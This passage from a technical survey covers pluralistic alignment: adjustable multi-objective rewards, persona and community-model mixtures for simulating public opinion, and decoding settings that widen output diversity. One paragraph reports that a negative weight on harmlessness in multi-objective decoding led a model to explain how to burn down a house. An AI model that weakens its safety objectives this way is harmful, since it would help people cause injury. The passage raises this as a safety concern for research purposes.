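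Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rewarded soups* that a single combined reward forces engineers to fix the trade-offs between objectives before training, which makes the choice hard for anyone else to see. With adjustable weights, people can choose after seeing what each setting produces. A weight on candor is also easier to interpret than a cluster of raters inferred from their comparisons.

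### What a weighted sum can reach

The usual method multiplies each reward by a weight and adds the results: r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. The best available trade-offs form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another.

The table shows scores from 0 to 10 for five possible replies to the short-story writer, followed by their totals under three weightings. The best total in each column is in bold.

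| Reply | Candor | Kindness | 80% candor | 50% candor | 20% candor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 10 | 1 | **8.2** | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Tactful | 8 | 7 | 7.8 | **7.5** | 7.2 |
| Cautious | 5 | 8 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Gentle | 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 6.0 | **8.4** |
| Muddled | 4 | 5 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

The muddled reply is not on the front, because the tactful reply is both more candid and kinder. The other four replies are on the front, but no weighting selects the cautious one. It comes closest when candor has a weight of one third, where the cautious reply scores 7.0 and the tactful and gentle replies both score 7.3. On a graph of candor against kindness, the cautious reply lies below the straight line between those two, and a weighted sum can't select a point below such a line.

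The cautious reply would still be the best choice for someone who insists on a kindness of at least 8 and then wants as much candor as possible. *MAVIS* (2025) describes a method called MOPO that similarly maximizes one objective while keeping every other at or above a threshold. *ParetoHqD* (2025) also cites the limits of weighted sums, and instead represents a preference as a direction in the space of rewards.

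The missing trade-off matters less if only averages count. A model that gives the tactful reply half the time and the gentle one half the time averages 5 for candor and 8.5 for kindness, which beats the cautious reply. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) gives conditions under which each average trade-off on the front can be reached with some weighting. In theory, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can meet these conditions. However, these are averages over many replies, and a writer who asks once gets only one.

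Changing the weights in equal steps also doesn't change the answers by equal amounts. In the example, raising the weight on candor from 34% to 74% changes nothing, but raising it just past 75% switches the reply from tactful to blunt. Jiang and colleagues' method trains models at several weights, measures the gaps between neighboring models' rewards, and adjusts the weights to make those gaps more even. They tested it on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, with rewards for the quality and factual accuracy of summaries. The standard deviation of the gaps fell from 65% of their average size to 30%.

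### Three ways to build the dial

The most direct method is to train a separate model for each weighting. The developer chooses the weights, adds up the weighted rewards, runs ordinary RLHF on the total, and repeats this for the next weighting. Each model is trained for the trade-off it will serve, but eleven settings require eleven training runs and eleven stored models.

Rewarded soups need only one training run per objective:

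1. Start from one instruction-tuned model and make a copy for each reward.
2. Train each copy on its own reward, for example one on candor and one on kindness.
3. Average the copies' parameters, number by number. For a weight of 70% on candor, each parameter is 0.7 times its value in the candor model plus 0.3 times its value in the kindness model.
4. Use the averaged model like any other. To change the trade-off, average again with different weights.

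Averaging models' parameters might not work, since a network's output doesn't change in proportion to its parameters. Rame and colleagues rely on the hypothesis that models trained from the same starting point stay close enough for averaging to work. Their proof that this approximately holds covers only a simplified case. In their tests on LLaMA-7B, the averaged models, called soups, came close to separate training. The area between each method's front and an ideal point, where lower is better, was 0.367 for soups and 0.340 for separate training on news summaries, and 1.176 and 1.186 on summaries of Reddit posts.

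Later results are less favorable to soups. Jiang and colleagues' summary test measured the area the front covers, so higher is better. Soups scored 0.75, while separate training at evenly spaced weights scored 3.76. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that averaging parameters is not guaranteed to produce the best model for a given weighting.

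They propose multi-objective decoding, which leaves the separately trained models intact and combines their predictions:

1. Train one model per objective from a shared reference model.
2. Give all of them the prompt and the reply so far.
3. For each possible next token, raise each model's probability for the reply so far plus that token to the power of the model's weight, and multiply the results.
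4. Add the token with the highest product to the reply, and repeat.

Suppose the candor model gives "flawed", "promising" and "uneven" probabilities of 60, 10 and 30% as the next word, and the kindness model gives them 5, 60 and 35%. With a weight of one half on each model, the weighted products are 0.17, 0.24 and 0.32. The system writes "uneven" because it has the highest product, although neither model ranked it first.

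The rule follows from the optimum of RLHF with a KL penalty, where each model's probability for a whole reply is proportional to π_ref · exp(r_i/β). Raising these probabilities to the powers w_i and multiplying them gives π_ref · exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)/β), up to a constant, which is exactly the optimum for the weighted reward. Choosing one token at a time only approximates this optimum.

The KL penalty is essential here. Without it, the candor model would write only the blunt reply and the kindness model only the gentle one, so neither model's probabilities would show that the tactful reply is a good compromise. Shi and colleagues use a similar example to show that no way of combining models trained without the penalty can always find the best answer. With the penalty, each model keeps some probability on other replies, and these probabilities contain the information needed to find the compromise.

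On Llama-2-7B, with equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, multi-objective decoding earned 12.8% more reward overall than averaging the models' parameters. Separate training was still better at balancing harmlessness with humor. Multi-objective decoding can also combine models of different sizes if they share a tokenizer. Shi and colleagues combined two 13B models with a 7B one. However, the method has to run every model for each token it generates.

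The method also accepts negative weights, which is a safety problem. With a weight of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, a system built from Alpaca-7B answered a question about how to burn down a house. Anyone who lets users adjust the weights therefore has to decide what range to allow.

Several newer methods train one model that takes the weights in its prompt. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) introduces one called MAESTRO, in which a prompt might begin "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". MAESTRO draws different weights throughout training and shifts toward those on which the current model performs worst. When asked which animals to hunt for fun, the trained Llama-2-7B listed some when all the weight was on helpfulness, added advice about laws and licenses when the weights were equal, and refused when all the weight was on harmlessness. Lee and colleagues report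 that MAESTRO matched or exceeded separate training on their assistant tasks, but they did not compare it with multi-objective decoding. The table shows what each method needs for two objectives and eleven settings, along with the computing time that Lee and colleagues measured.

| Method | Models trained | Models run per token | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per weighting | 11 | 1 | 101.9 |
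| Rewarded soups | 2 | 1 | 18.5 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 2 | 2 | not tested |
| Weights in the prompt (MAESTRO) | 1 | 1 | 9.0 |

Another option is to keep a small set of models that together serve many weightings reasonably well, as *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) proposes.

### Which objectives need a dial

Adjustable weights are useful only if the objectives compete. However, *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) found that when two objectives favor different responses in the same pair, they push the model's parameters in conflicting directions and worsen the trade-offs it can reach. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes such interference as a persistent failure of training on combined rewards.

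In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested whether two simple measurements can predict the conflict between two objectives before training. The first, the conflict rate, is the share of response pairs in which a different response is better on each objective. The second is the correlation between the scores that a reward model gives on the two objectives to the starting model's answers to a set of prompts.

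The experiments paired helpfulness with each of seven other objectives. Four came from HelpSteer, where people scored the responses, and three from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 did. The experiments used MODPO, which extends DPO to two objectives, to train Llama-2-7B on the HelpSteer pairs and Alpaca-7B on the UltraFeedback pairs, with a separate model for each of five or six weights. MODPO learns from comparisons of helpfulness, but pushes less hard toward the more helpful response when that response is worse on the other objective. A reward model scored the trained models' answers to 400 new prompts.

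| Objective paired with helpfulness | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (HelpSteer) | 0.98 | 2.7% | all |
| Coherence (HelpSteer) | 0.91 | 6.7% | all |
| Complexity (HelpSteer) | 0.10 | 20.2% | two of five |
| Longer answers (HelpSteer) | −0.16 | 22.6% | one of six |
| Shorter answers (HelpSteer) | 0.16 | 77.4% | none |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 0.85 | 18.1% | none |
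| Following instructions (UltraFeedback) | 0.88 | 16.4% | none |
| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | 0.81 | 19.2% | none |

On HelpSteer, the measurements mostly predicted the outcome. Correctness and helpfulness improved together at every weight, so Tsoi and Dönmez argue that letting users adjust the weight between them would offer a false choice. Brevity did need an adjustable weight, because it traded off against helpfulness. Answers averaged 41 words and scored 0.57 for helpfulness when helpfulness had a weight of 0.1, and averaged 217 words and scored 0.70 when the weight was 0.8.

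On UltraFeedback, the high correlations wrongly suggested that the objectives would improve together. Every model got worse on the second one. Much of this apparent conflict came from how the models generated text. Some averaged more than 900 words per answer, and over 95% of their answers repeated a sequence of words. When the researchers had the same models answer again with repetition suppressed, scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 on average. Honesty and instruction following then exceeded the starting model's scores at every weight, while truthfulness stayed below. The same reward model scored both sets of answers, so it's unclear whether the answers improved or the reward model just gives repetitive text lower scores.

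In a separate test on helpfulness and harmlessness, Tsoi and Dönmez compared two ways of approximating a model for a setting that fell between those of their trained models. Averaging the parameters of the two nearest models gave scores that differed from a directly trained model's by 1.14 points on average, compared with 1.69 points for using the single nearest of six models. Helpfulness ranged over about 11 points across those six. Averaging was much less accurate at some settings, so they recommend training directly when a setting has to be exact.

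These experiments used only one training run per model. The objectives are qualities of writing and assistance, so the experiments don't test whether political or moral disagreements can be reduced to weights in the same way.

### A dial does not represent a population

If an operator sets the weights on the objectives, every user gets the same trade-off. With a weak KL penalty, the model will also give the highest-scoring reply nearly every time, as it would with a single reward. If users set the weights themselves, answers vary between users, but each user sees only the trade-off they asked for. Rame and colleagues warn that this could reinforce people's biases and polarize public debate.

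Adjustable weights offer steerable pluralism, but a model that follows its settings perfectly may still give answers in proportions that don't match any real population's. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found none that met their criteria for testing steerable pluralism against a whole population.

A deeper objection is that two people with identical weights can still disagree. Suppose both give the same weights to children's prospects and low taxes. The one who believes that more money improves schools may call education spending a top priority, while the one who doesn't may oppose any increase. People can also disagree about what an objective means. One writer thinks it is kind for feedback to leave out a story's worst flaw, and another finds that insulting. A single reward for kindness pools their judgments, so each objective still has the problem of pooled raters.

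Adding more objectives would capture some of these differences, and Rame and colleagues suggest continually training on new rewards. But *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) tested up to ten values, rights and duties as objectives and found that performance fell as more were added, even with a method designed to protect the worst-served objective.

Defenders of adjustable weights can reply that a developer could measure how people's weights vary and sample from that distribution. A representative sample of people would choose between replies that trade candor for kindness, and the developer would estimate each person's weights from those choices. The system would then use the weights of one randomly chosen person for each conversation. Suppose 30% of people put more than three quarters of the weight on candor, 20% put less than a third on it, and the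 rest fall in between. In the short-story example, the system would give the blunt reply 30% of the time, the gentle one 20% and the tactful one 50%.

Using the population's average weights would not preserve the spread of views. If half of the people put 90% of the weight on candor and half put 10%, the average is 50%, and everyone gets the tactful reply, which is nobody's first choice. Multi-objective decoding can also reduce the spread. Suppose one model gives answer A 99% of the time and another gives answer B 99% of the time. Multiplying their probabilities, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 as exponents, gives A about 71%, and always taking the top answer raises that to 100%. Averaging the probabilities with the same weights would give A about 60%.

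No known published test draws weights from a measured population. Rame and colleagues assume that users' weights are spread evenly between the two rewards, and Lee and colleagues choose weights that expose a model's weaknesses. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) comes closer by learning from responses that people preferred, but it infers suitable weights for each prompt, not the range of weights in a population. A proper test would sample weights from that range and compare the resulting answers with survey shares on new questions. Even if the shares matched, people who want the cautious reply would never get it, because no weighting selects it.

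## Combining the answers of several personas or community models

A developer can simulate the parts of a population separately instead of fitting all of its disagreement into one model. Each part gets its own persona (a description that the model answers from) or its own small model, and a stated rule combines the answers. Supporters like that anyone can inspect the parts and see how much weight each one gets. Averaging the answers also protects minority answers in a way that many other methods don't.

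### The mixture formula and the choice of weights

If a population divides into groups, the share of people who give answer y to question x is

P(y|x) = Σ w_g · P(y|x, g)

where w_g is group g's share of the population and P(y|x, g) is the share of that group that gives the answer. On the education question, for example, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 turn the Democrats' 66% and the Republicans' 36% for "a top priority" into the national 54%.

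An answer's probability in the mixture is at least a group's weight multiplied by the answer's probability within that group. If a group with 5% of the weight always answers "should not be done", the mixture gives that answer at least 5% of the time, whatever the other groups prefer. Multiplying models' probabilities, as multi-objective decoding does, gives no such guarantee, because a low probability from one model can bring the combined probability close to zero.

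This protection works only if each group's simulated answers vary enough. Suppose the Democratic persona always answers "a top priority" and the Republican persona always answers "important, but not a top priority". The mixture is then 60/40, and the positions of the remaining 12% of the public disappear. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned model can indeed give the same answer in 200 out of 200 calls.

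The formula also requires groups that don't overlap. In a mixture of Democrats, Republicans and people over 65, older Democrats would count twice. Often nobody knows the right weights, so developers weight every persona equally. Duplicates then distort the result, as they do in an ensemble of reward functions. In the table, the younger and older members of each party have identical opinions.

| Personas | "A top priority", equal weights | "A top priority", population weights |
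|---|---|---|
| Democrat, Republican | 51% | 54% |
| Democrat, younger Republican, older Republican | 46% | 54% |
| Younger Democrat, older Democrat, Republican | 56% | 54% |

Splitting the Republican persona in two lowers the total by five points with equal weights, but doesn't change it with population weights, because the two halves share the original weight of 0.4.

### Persona prompting

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby et al., 2022) applied this idea to whole survey samples. A language model has learned both P(B), how common each kind of personal background is in its training text, and P(V|B), how people with a given background vote. The paper's method, silicon sampling, replaces the model's skewed P(B) with backgrounds from a representative survey. It works like the mixture formula with one persona per respondent, and it is accurate only if the model gets P(V|B) right.

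They tested this on GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model released in 2020. For each respondent in the American National Election Studies, they wrote a prompt with up to ten facts in the first person, including race, age, party, ideology and church attendance. The prompt ended with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", and they recorded the probability of each candidate's name. "Agreement" in the table is the share of respondents whose reported vote matched the candidate their persona favored.

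| Election | Republican share, personas | Republican share, respondents | Agreement, everyone | Agreement, pure independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 53% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it can't have memorized the 2020 result. However, the prompts stated each person's party and ideology, which make most votes easy to guess. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans but not much better than chance for independents. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists also find independents unusually hard to predict.

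In another test, GPT-3 listed four words to describe each party's supporters. Human judges thought people had written 61.2% of its lists, compared with 61.7% of the lists people did write. The researchers also measured how strongly pairs of survey answers go together, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found that the simulated data scored 0.026 lower on average than the human data. They claim only that many personas together resemble a population, not that each persona reproduces the person it was based on.

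### Training a model for each community

Persona prompting relies on one model to know every group. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) instead train small models on text from different communities and let a larger model draw on them:

1. Make six copies of Mistral-7B-Instruct and train each on one body of text. The six cover left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning material from news outlets and from social media.
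2. Give the user's question to all six, and have each write a comment.
3. Pass the comments to the main model. The developer needs its outputs and token probabilities but not its parameters, so a commercial model can fill this role.
4. Combine the comments in the way that suits the aim. For Overton pluralism, the main model summarizes all of them in one response. For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best fits the requested perspective and answers on that basis. For distributional pluralism, it answers the question once with each comment, and the system takes a weighted average of the six distributions.

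The Overton test measured what share of the human values relevant to a situation appeared in the response. Coverage rose by 68.5% on average, from a low base. With the six default community models, responses covered only 15% of the listed values when Llama-2-13B was the main model and 29% when ChatGPT was. The summary is a weak point, because only about half of the community models' comments were reflected in the final response, and a third of the response's sentences matched no comment. Averaging distributions doesn't lose a community's contribution in this way.

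In the distributional test, on GlobalOpinionQA, the average Jensen-Shannon distance from national opinion fell from 0.435 to 0.316 for ChatGPT and from 0.322 to 0.286 for the chat version of Llama-2-13B. When the main model had not gone through alignment training, the system's distance was 0.274 for both model families.

Because the default community models learned mostly from American and other Western sources, the average improvement was 25.8% for the United States but 9.3% for Nigeria. With the base version of Llama-2-13B, the distance for Nigeria grew from 0.274 to 0.296. Feng and colleagues then added a seventh model trained on descriptions of African culture, which reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by an average of 6.7%. An Asian model reduced it by an average of 5.2% for Japan and India, and results for unrelated countries held up in both cases. The best practical argument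 for separate models is that a developer can fill a gap like this without retraining anything else. Still, one model can represent a whole continent only crudely. For American groups, Suh and colleagues found that Modular Pluralism was further from public opinion than giving every answer option an equal share.

### Several perspectives within each group

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, try to capture disagreement within groups as well as between them. Their system needs no survey answers and no additional training:

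1. For each question and country, choose the relevant attributes. Age and gender are always included, and a language model decides whether to add education, religion or ethnicity.
2. List every combination of these attributes. Estimate each group's population share by multiplying published shares, then have a language model remove implausible combinations.
3. Write a persona for each group, followed by several different perspectives that people in the group might hold on the question.
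4. Have a model answer the question from each perspective, and record its probabilities for the options.
5. Average the distributions within each group, then average across groups.

Because the system averages within groups first, writing more perspectives for one group doesn't increase its influence. The multiplication in step 2 is cruder because it treats traits as independent. If 20% of a country's adults are over 65 and 30% have no religion, it puts 6% of adults in both categories, which is too high if older people are more religious.

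The table gives Jensen-Shannon distances on GlobalOpinionQA, averaged over 28,763 question-country pairs. The plain prompt names only the country, and Demographic Pluralism uses equal weights.

| Answering model | Plain prompt | Modular Pluralism | Demographic Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.322 | 0.329 | 0.287 |
| Phi-3.5-Instruct | 0.418 | 0.337 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.268 |
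| Qwen3-14B | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.276 |

Wu and colleagues computed the distributions at a temperature of 0.1, which may exaggerate the gains over plain prompting. That temperature turns a 60/40 split into about 98/2. A plain prompt gives one such sharpened distribution per question, while their method averages many, so their method would recover some spread even if the perspectives contained little information about real people.

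They also compared Demographic Pluralism with Cao and colleagues' method of training on survey shares, using questions that the trained models had not seen. Demographic Pluralism was closer to public opinion with three of the four models, but training did much better with Mistral-7B, scoring 0.217 compared with 0.292 (lower is better). Training Qwen2.5-7B gave 0.539, worse than the 0.394 from a plain prompt, so at least one of the three favorable comparisons was with a training run that apparently failed.

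Accuracy depended heavily on having several perspectives per group. When Qwen2.5-7B answered from only one perspective per group, its distance from national opinion rose from 0.211 to 0.314, and its distance from the groups' own opinions rose from 0.267 to 0.381. These figures cover the countries where the researchers could check groups against individual survey records. Even in the full system, the groups are less accurate than the national totals, because some of the groups' errors cancel out in the totals. Using Qwen3-32B instead of the 7B model to write more elaborate perspectives made them more varied but slightly increased the distance, from 0.268 to 0.279.

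Equal weights worked slightly better than estimated population weights for all four models, by at most 0.008. This is odd if the mixture formula is correct. Wu and colleagues found that the simulated answers tended to be less accurate for groups with more weight, so population weights gave the worst estimates more influence. They don't know why larger groups had larger errors, and they warn against treating equal weights as a general rule.

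### Personas that flatten or misportray people

All of these systems assume that a persona answers roughly as members of the group would. In tests against real respondents, personas often get the averages about right but vary too little. One test gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo personas that matched 7,530 respondents in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies. As each persona, the model rated feelings towards groups such as immigrants, Christians and the two parties from 0 to 100. The average ratings were close to the human ones, but the gap between partisans' ratings of their own side and the other side had a standard deviation of 16.1 points among personas and 31.4 among people. The personas also exaggerated hostility between the parties. In statistical models that relate the ratings to traits such as age and income, 48% of the estimated effects differed significantly from those in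 the human data, and about a third of these had the opposite sign.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, examined personas' free-text answers. They recruited 3,200 people and covered 16 American identities, including Black women, Generation Z and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others imagined how a member would answer. They compared both sets of answers with 100 responses per identity from each of four models: Llama-2-Chat 7B, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.

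Misportrayal means that a persona resembles outsiders' imitations of a group more than it resembles the group's members. The researchers tested for it with a question about what life is like for the group in American society. They made 24 comparisons per identity (six measures of similarity for each of the four models). The persona was significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the problem was much weaker for White people but remained common for the other two groups, and it also affected women and Generation Z. When GPT-4 discussed immigration as a person with impaired vision, it focused on being unable to see crowds at the border. The effect did not appear in tasks such as judging whether a message is toxic, where identity made little difference to the answers.

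They suggest this happens because online text rarely states who wrote it. When a passage mentions that someone is blind or non-binary, the writer may well be someone else. A model that associates the label with such passages therefore learns how others describe the group. Consistent with this explanation, prompts that used a name common among Black Americans, such as Darnell Pierre, usually produced answers closer to those of Black participants than prompts that used the label "Black man" did.

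The responses were also less varied than the human ones for almost every model, identity and measure. When the researchers sorted 100 responses into five categories, those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. The models often described non-binary people as uniformly struggling to have their pronouns respected, while the participants mentioned differences in pronouns and disagreements about who counts as non-binary. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4's text became incoherent, but its answers were still less varied in meaning than people's.

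Wang and colleagues expect newer models to have the same problems, because they attribute the flattening to cross-entropy loss, which they say rewards the most likely text. This part of their argument is doubtful, since cross-entropy is lowest when a model reproduces the frequencies in its data. Post-training is a more plausible cause. But preference optimization can't be the whole explanation, because Wizard Vicuna, which they included as a model without alignment training, also gave flat answers.

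The problems have persisted in newer models, though the evidence is less detailed. FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) summarizes a test by the analyst G. Elliott Morris and Verasight, a survey company with a commercial interest in polling real people. The models' estimates of President Trump's approval and of voting intention were off by 4 to 23 points. The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points, and errors reached 15 points for Black respondents and 30 for Pacific Islanders. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with a large survey on American policy and found that the models did poorly on subgroups and were highly sensitive to prompt wording. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that samples from GPT 5.4 also differ meaningfully from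 human ones.

However, demographic labels do carry some information about the people they are meant to represent. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that in simulations of the European Social Survey, naming the respondent's country raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. The practical question is how to add information that the labels lack.

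### Profiles built from people's own answers

Defenders of personas can argue that most of these failures come from descriptions with too little detail. Given only a few demographic facts, the model fills in the rest with whatever it associates with the label. The methods guide *AI-generated survey data* therefore recommends building personas from interviews where accuracy is critical. Taking complete profiles from real respondents, as silicon sampling does, also preserves the actual combinations of age, religion and education, so researchers don't have to estimate how common each combination is by multiplying the separate shares.

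In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) predict a person's answers without using demographics. Gemini 1.5 Pro reads some of the person's past answers and writes a short description of the values that could explain them. A second model, Gemma-2-9B, then predicts the person's other answers from this value profile. They measure the information in a profile by how much it reduces the prediction loss. For example, if the loss is 1.00 with no information about the person, 0.80 with the original answers and 0.85 with the profile, the profile preserves three quarters of the usable information in those answers.

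Value profiles preserved more than 70% on the four largest datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments. They contained more usable information than demographics in four of the five datasets that recorded demographics. The exception was OpinionQA, where political affiliation is very helpful.

Clusters of people with similar values could serve as the groups in a mixture. The researchers drew up 100 candidate profiles, picked the few that best predicted the raters' answers, and assigned each rater to one of them. With only two clusters, the assignments preserved 51% of the usable information on OpinionQA and 60% on the toxicity data. With eight, they predicted answers about as well as individual profiles did. Each cluster's weight would be its share of the raters, as long as the raters are a representative sample. Raters fell less neatly into clusters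 on hate speech and moral judgments, either because the method missed the right clusters or because people disagree in too many ways.

Developers need answers from the people a value profile describes, so they can't build profiles for a country where nobody has run a suitable survey.

### Drawing a group's views out of a base model

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, try to do without most of that data. They assume that a base model has absorbed the views of many groups from its training text, and that the views of any one group fit together. If people in a country take a certain position on religion, for instance, this makes some positions on family law more likely. Their method looks for the set of answers that fits together best:

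1. Choose a persona, such as people in Turkey, and a set of survey questions.
2. Assign a random answer to each question.
3. Score the whole set by how well the base model can predict each answer from the persona's other answers.
4. Change an answer and compute the score again. Keep changes that raise the score and, early in the search, some that lower it, so that the search doesn't settle too soon.
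5. Repeat from several random starting points and keep the set with the highest score.
6. Put these questions and answers into the prompt of an instruction-tuned model as examples of the persona's views, then ask it new questions.

With Llama-3.1-70B, these examples worked as well as real survey answers. The model predicted a country's most common answer 71.7% of the time on GlobalOpinionQA, compared with 71.2% when the examples came from the survey. For American political affiliations on OpinionQA, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. Sets of answers constructed to be just as accurate but less coherent did about eight points worse on both datasets. With smaller models, the method gave only about half to two thirds of the benefit of real answers on GlobalOpinionQA.

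Despite these averages, the examples didn't significantly help for Nigeria, Russia or political independents, and they made predictions for Brazil worse. A small amount of human data greatly improved the worst case, Nigeria. The researchers looked up the real survey answers to the four questions on which predictions for Nigeria were least certain, held those answers constant and ran the search again. Accuracy rose by more than 30 points, to 70%, compared with 42% when they chose the four questions at random.

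But coherence is a risky guide to what people think, because a stereotype is also coherent and may be easier for a model to predict than the mixed views of actual people. The lack of improvement for independents fits this concern, because their views don't follow a party line. Mahbub and colleagues acknowledge that the method recovers patterns in text, which may misrepresent regions with little presence online. The method also aims for each group's most common answer. A perfect Republican persona would therefore give the same answer on education spending every time, and if that answer wasn't "top priority", the 36% of Republicans who chose it would not be represented.

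### Telling a representative persona from a stereotype

A stereotyped Republican persona might call education spending a top priority 5% of the time, while one that represents Republicans should do so about 36% of the time. Survey questions on which a group's answers differ from the stereotype are therefore more informative than questions on which the two match, such as whether strong Republicans vote Republican.

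A persona should also reproduce how much members of the group disagree with each other and how much the group differs from others. Wu and Bodhwani caution that a model can react strongly to a label while exaggerating differences that barely exist among real respondents. Wang and colleagues' design is suitable for written answers because it shows whether a persona is closer to members of the group or to outsiders who imitate them.

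The test questions should come from surveys published after the model's training data ends, because the model may repeat earlier results it has memorized. The match should also hold when the prompt is reworded or when the settings that *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines are changed, such as the model, the temperature and the amount of demographic detail. If the match holds for only one combination of prompt and settings, the developer may have found it by chance.

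Argyle, Busby and colleagues, who helped to establish persona prompting, now urge social scientists to focus on whether a model's output supports valid conclusions about real people (*Arti-“fickle” Intelligence*, 2025). Checking this requires human answers from the group being simulated, and a developer who has enough of them could train on them directly. Personas are most useful where a modest number of human answers can show that they work on a subject. The developer can then use them for related questions that no survey has asked. This check is hardest for the groups with the fewest survey answers, such as Pacific Islanders in American polls.

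## Decoding methods that widen the range of outputs

Changing how a model's probabilities are turned into text is the easiest way to get more varied answers, because it needs no training run or new data. An application can also make this change for some questions and not others, so the same model can give its most probable answer to an arithmetic problem and sample more widely for a question about education spending. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, add that such fixes work immediately and that anyone can use them, whereas only developers can retrain a model. However, users can change only the settings that a developer exposes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, has no temperature setting, according to *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026).

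### What temperature can and can't change

Dividing every logit by a temperature T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T)

Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02. Sampling at temperature 2 takes their square roots, which are 0.959, 0.245 and 0.141, and divides each by their sum, 1.345. The new probabilities are about 0.71, 0.18 and 0.11, so the combined probability of the two minority answers rises from 8% to 29%.

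Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between two answers to the power 1/T. The first answer is 15.3 times as likely as the second at temperature 1 and 3.9 times as likely at temperature 2. At higher temperatures the ratio approaches 1 but never falls below it. Temperature can therefore correct a model that is too confident, but not one that ranks a minority view above the majority's. If the public actually splits 30/60/10 on these answers, the total variation distance between the model's answers and the public's is 0.62 at temperature 1. Raising the temperature lowers the distance towards a limit of 0.27, where the model gives each answer a probability of one third, as it would for any other question with three options.

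Choosing the temperature is also difficult. Liu and colleagues found across six models that results from temperature-scaled probabilities depended heavily on the temperature used. Jo notes that picking the best temperature for each question requires having the survey answers in advance.

In longer text, the risk of an unsuitable token at each step rises steeply with temperature. Suppose the right next word has a probability of 99%, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 1% equally. The model picks an unsuitable token 1% of the time at temperature 1, about 50% at temperature 1.5, and about 90% at temperature 2. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity* found that, across 990 ideas from GPT-4o, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of categories only from 22 to 23, and at 2.0 the text was often too garbled to categorize.

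The effect of temperature varies greatly between models. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) compared people's word associations with 100 responses from each model. At temperature 2, Mistral (7B) gave an average of 33.8 different associations per word, Llama (8B) gave 27.5 and Qwen (32B) gave 2.6, while people gave 38.4. Qwen's most likely answers had such high logits that even this temperature barely affected them. Higher temperatures also made the models' answers less typical of people's answers.

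### Truncation removes rare answers first

Developers often discard the least probable tokens before sampling to keep out unsuitable ones. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. If p is 0.9 and one of three answers has a probability of 92%, that answer reaches the threshold alone, so both minority answers are discarded.

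Min-p sampling, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Turning Up the Heat*, sets a threshold relative to the probability of the most likely token. A setting of 0.1 keeps every token at least a tenth as likely as the top one. In this example, the top answer has a probability of 0.92, so the threshold is 0.1 × 0.92 = 0.092, which again removes both minority answers.

| Procedure | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
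|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 92% | 6% | 2% |
| Top-p at 0.9 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Min-p at 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Min-p at 0.05 | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Temperature 2, then either top-p at 0.9 or min-p at 0.1 | 71% | 18% | 11% |
| Either top-p at 0.9 or min-p at 0.1, then temperature 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The order of the steps matters because no temperature can bring back an answer that truncation has removed. Truncation can also distort the output of a model that has the right distribution. If a model matched the public exactly on education spending, top-p at 0.9 would remove "should not be done" because the other three options add up to 96%. Min-p at 0.1 would remove it too, because its 3.9% share is less than a tenth of the most common answer's 53.8%.

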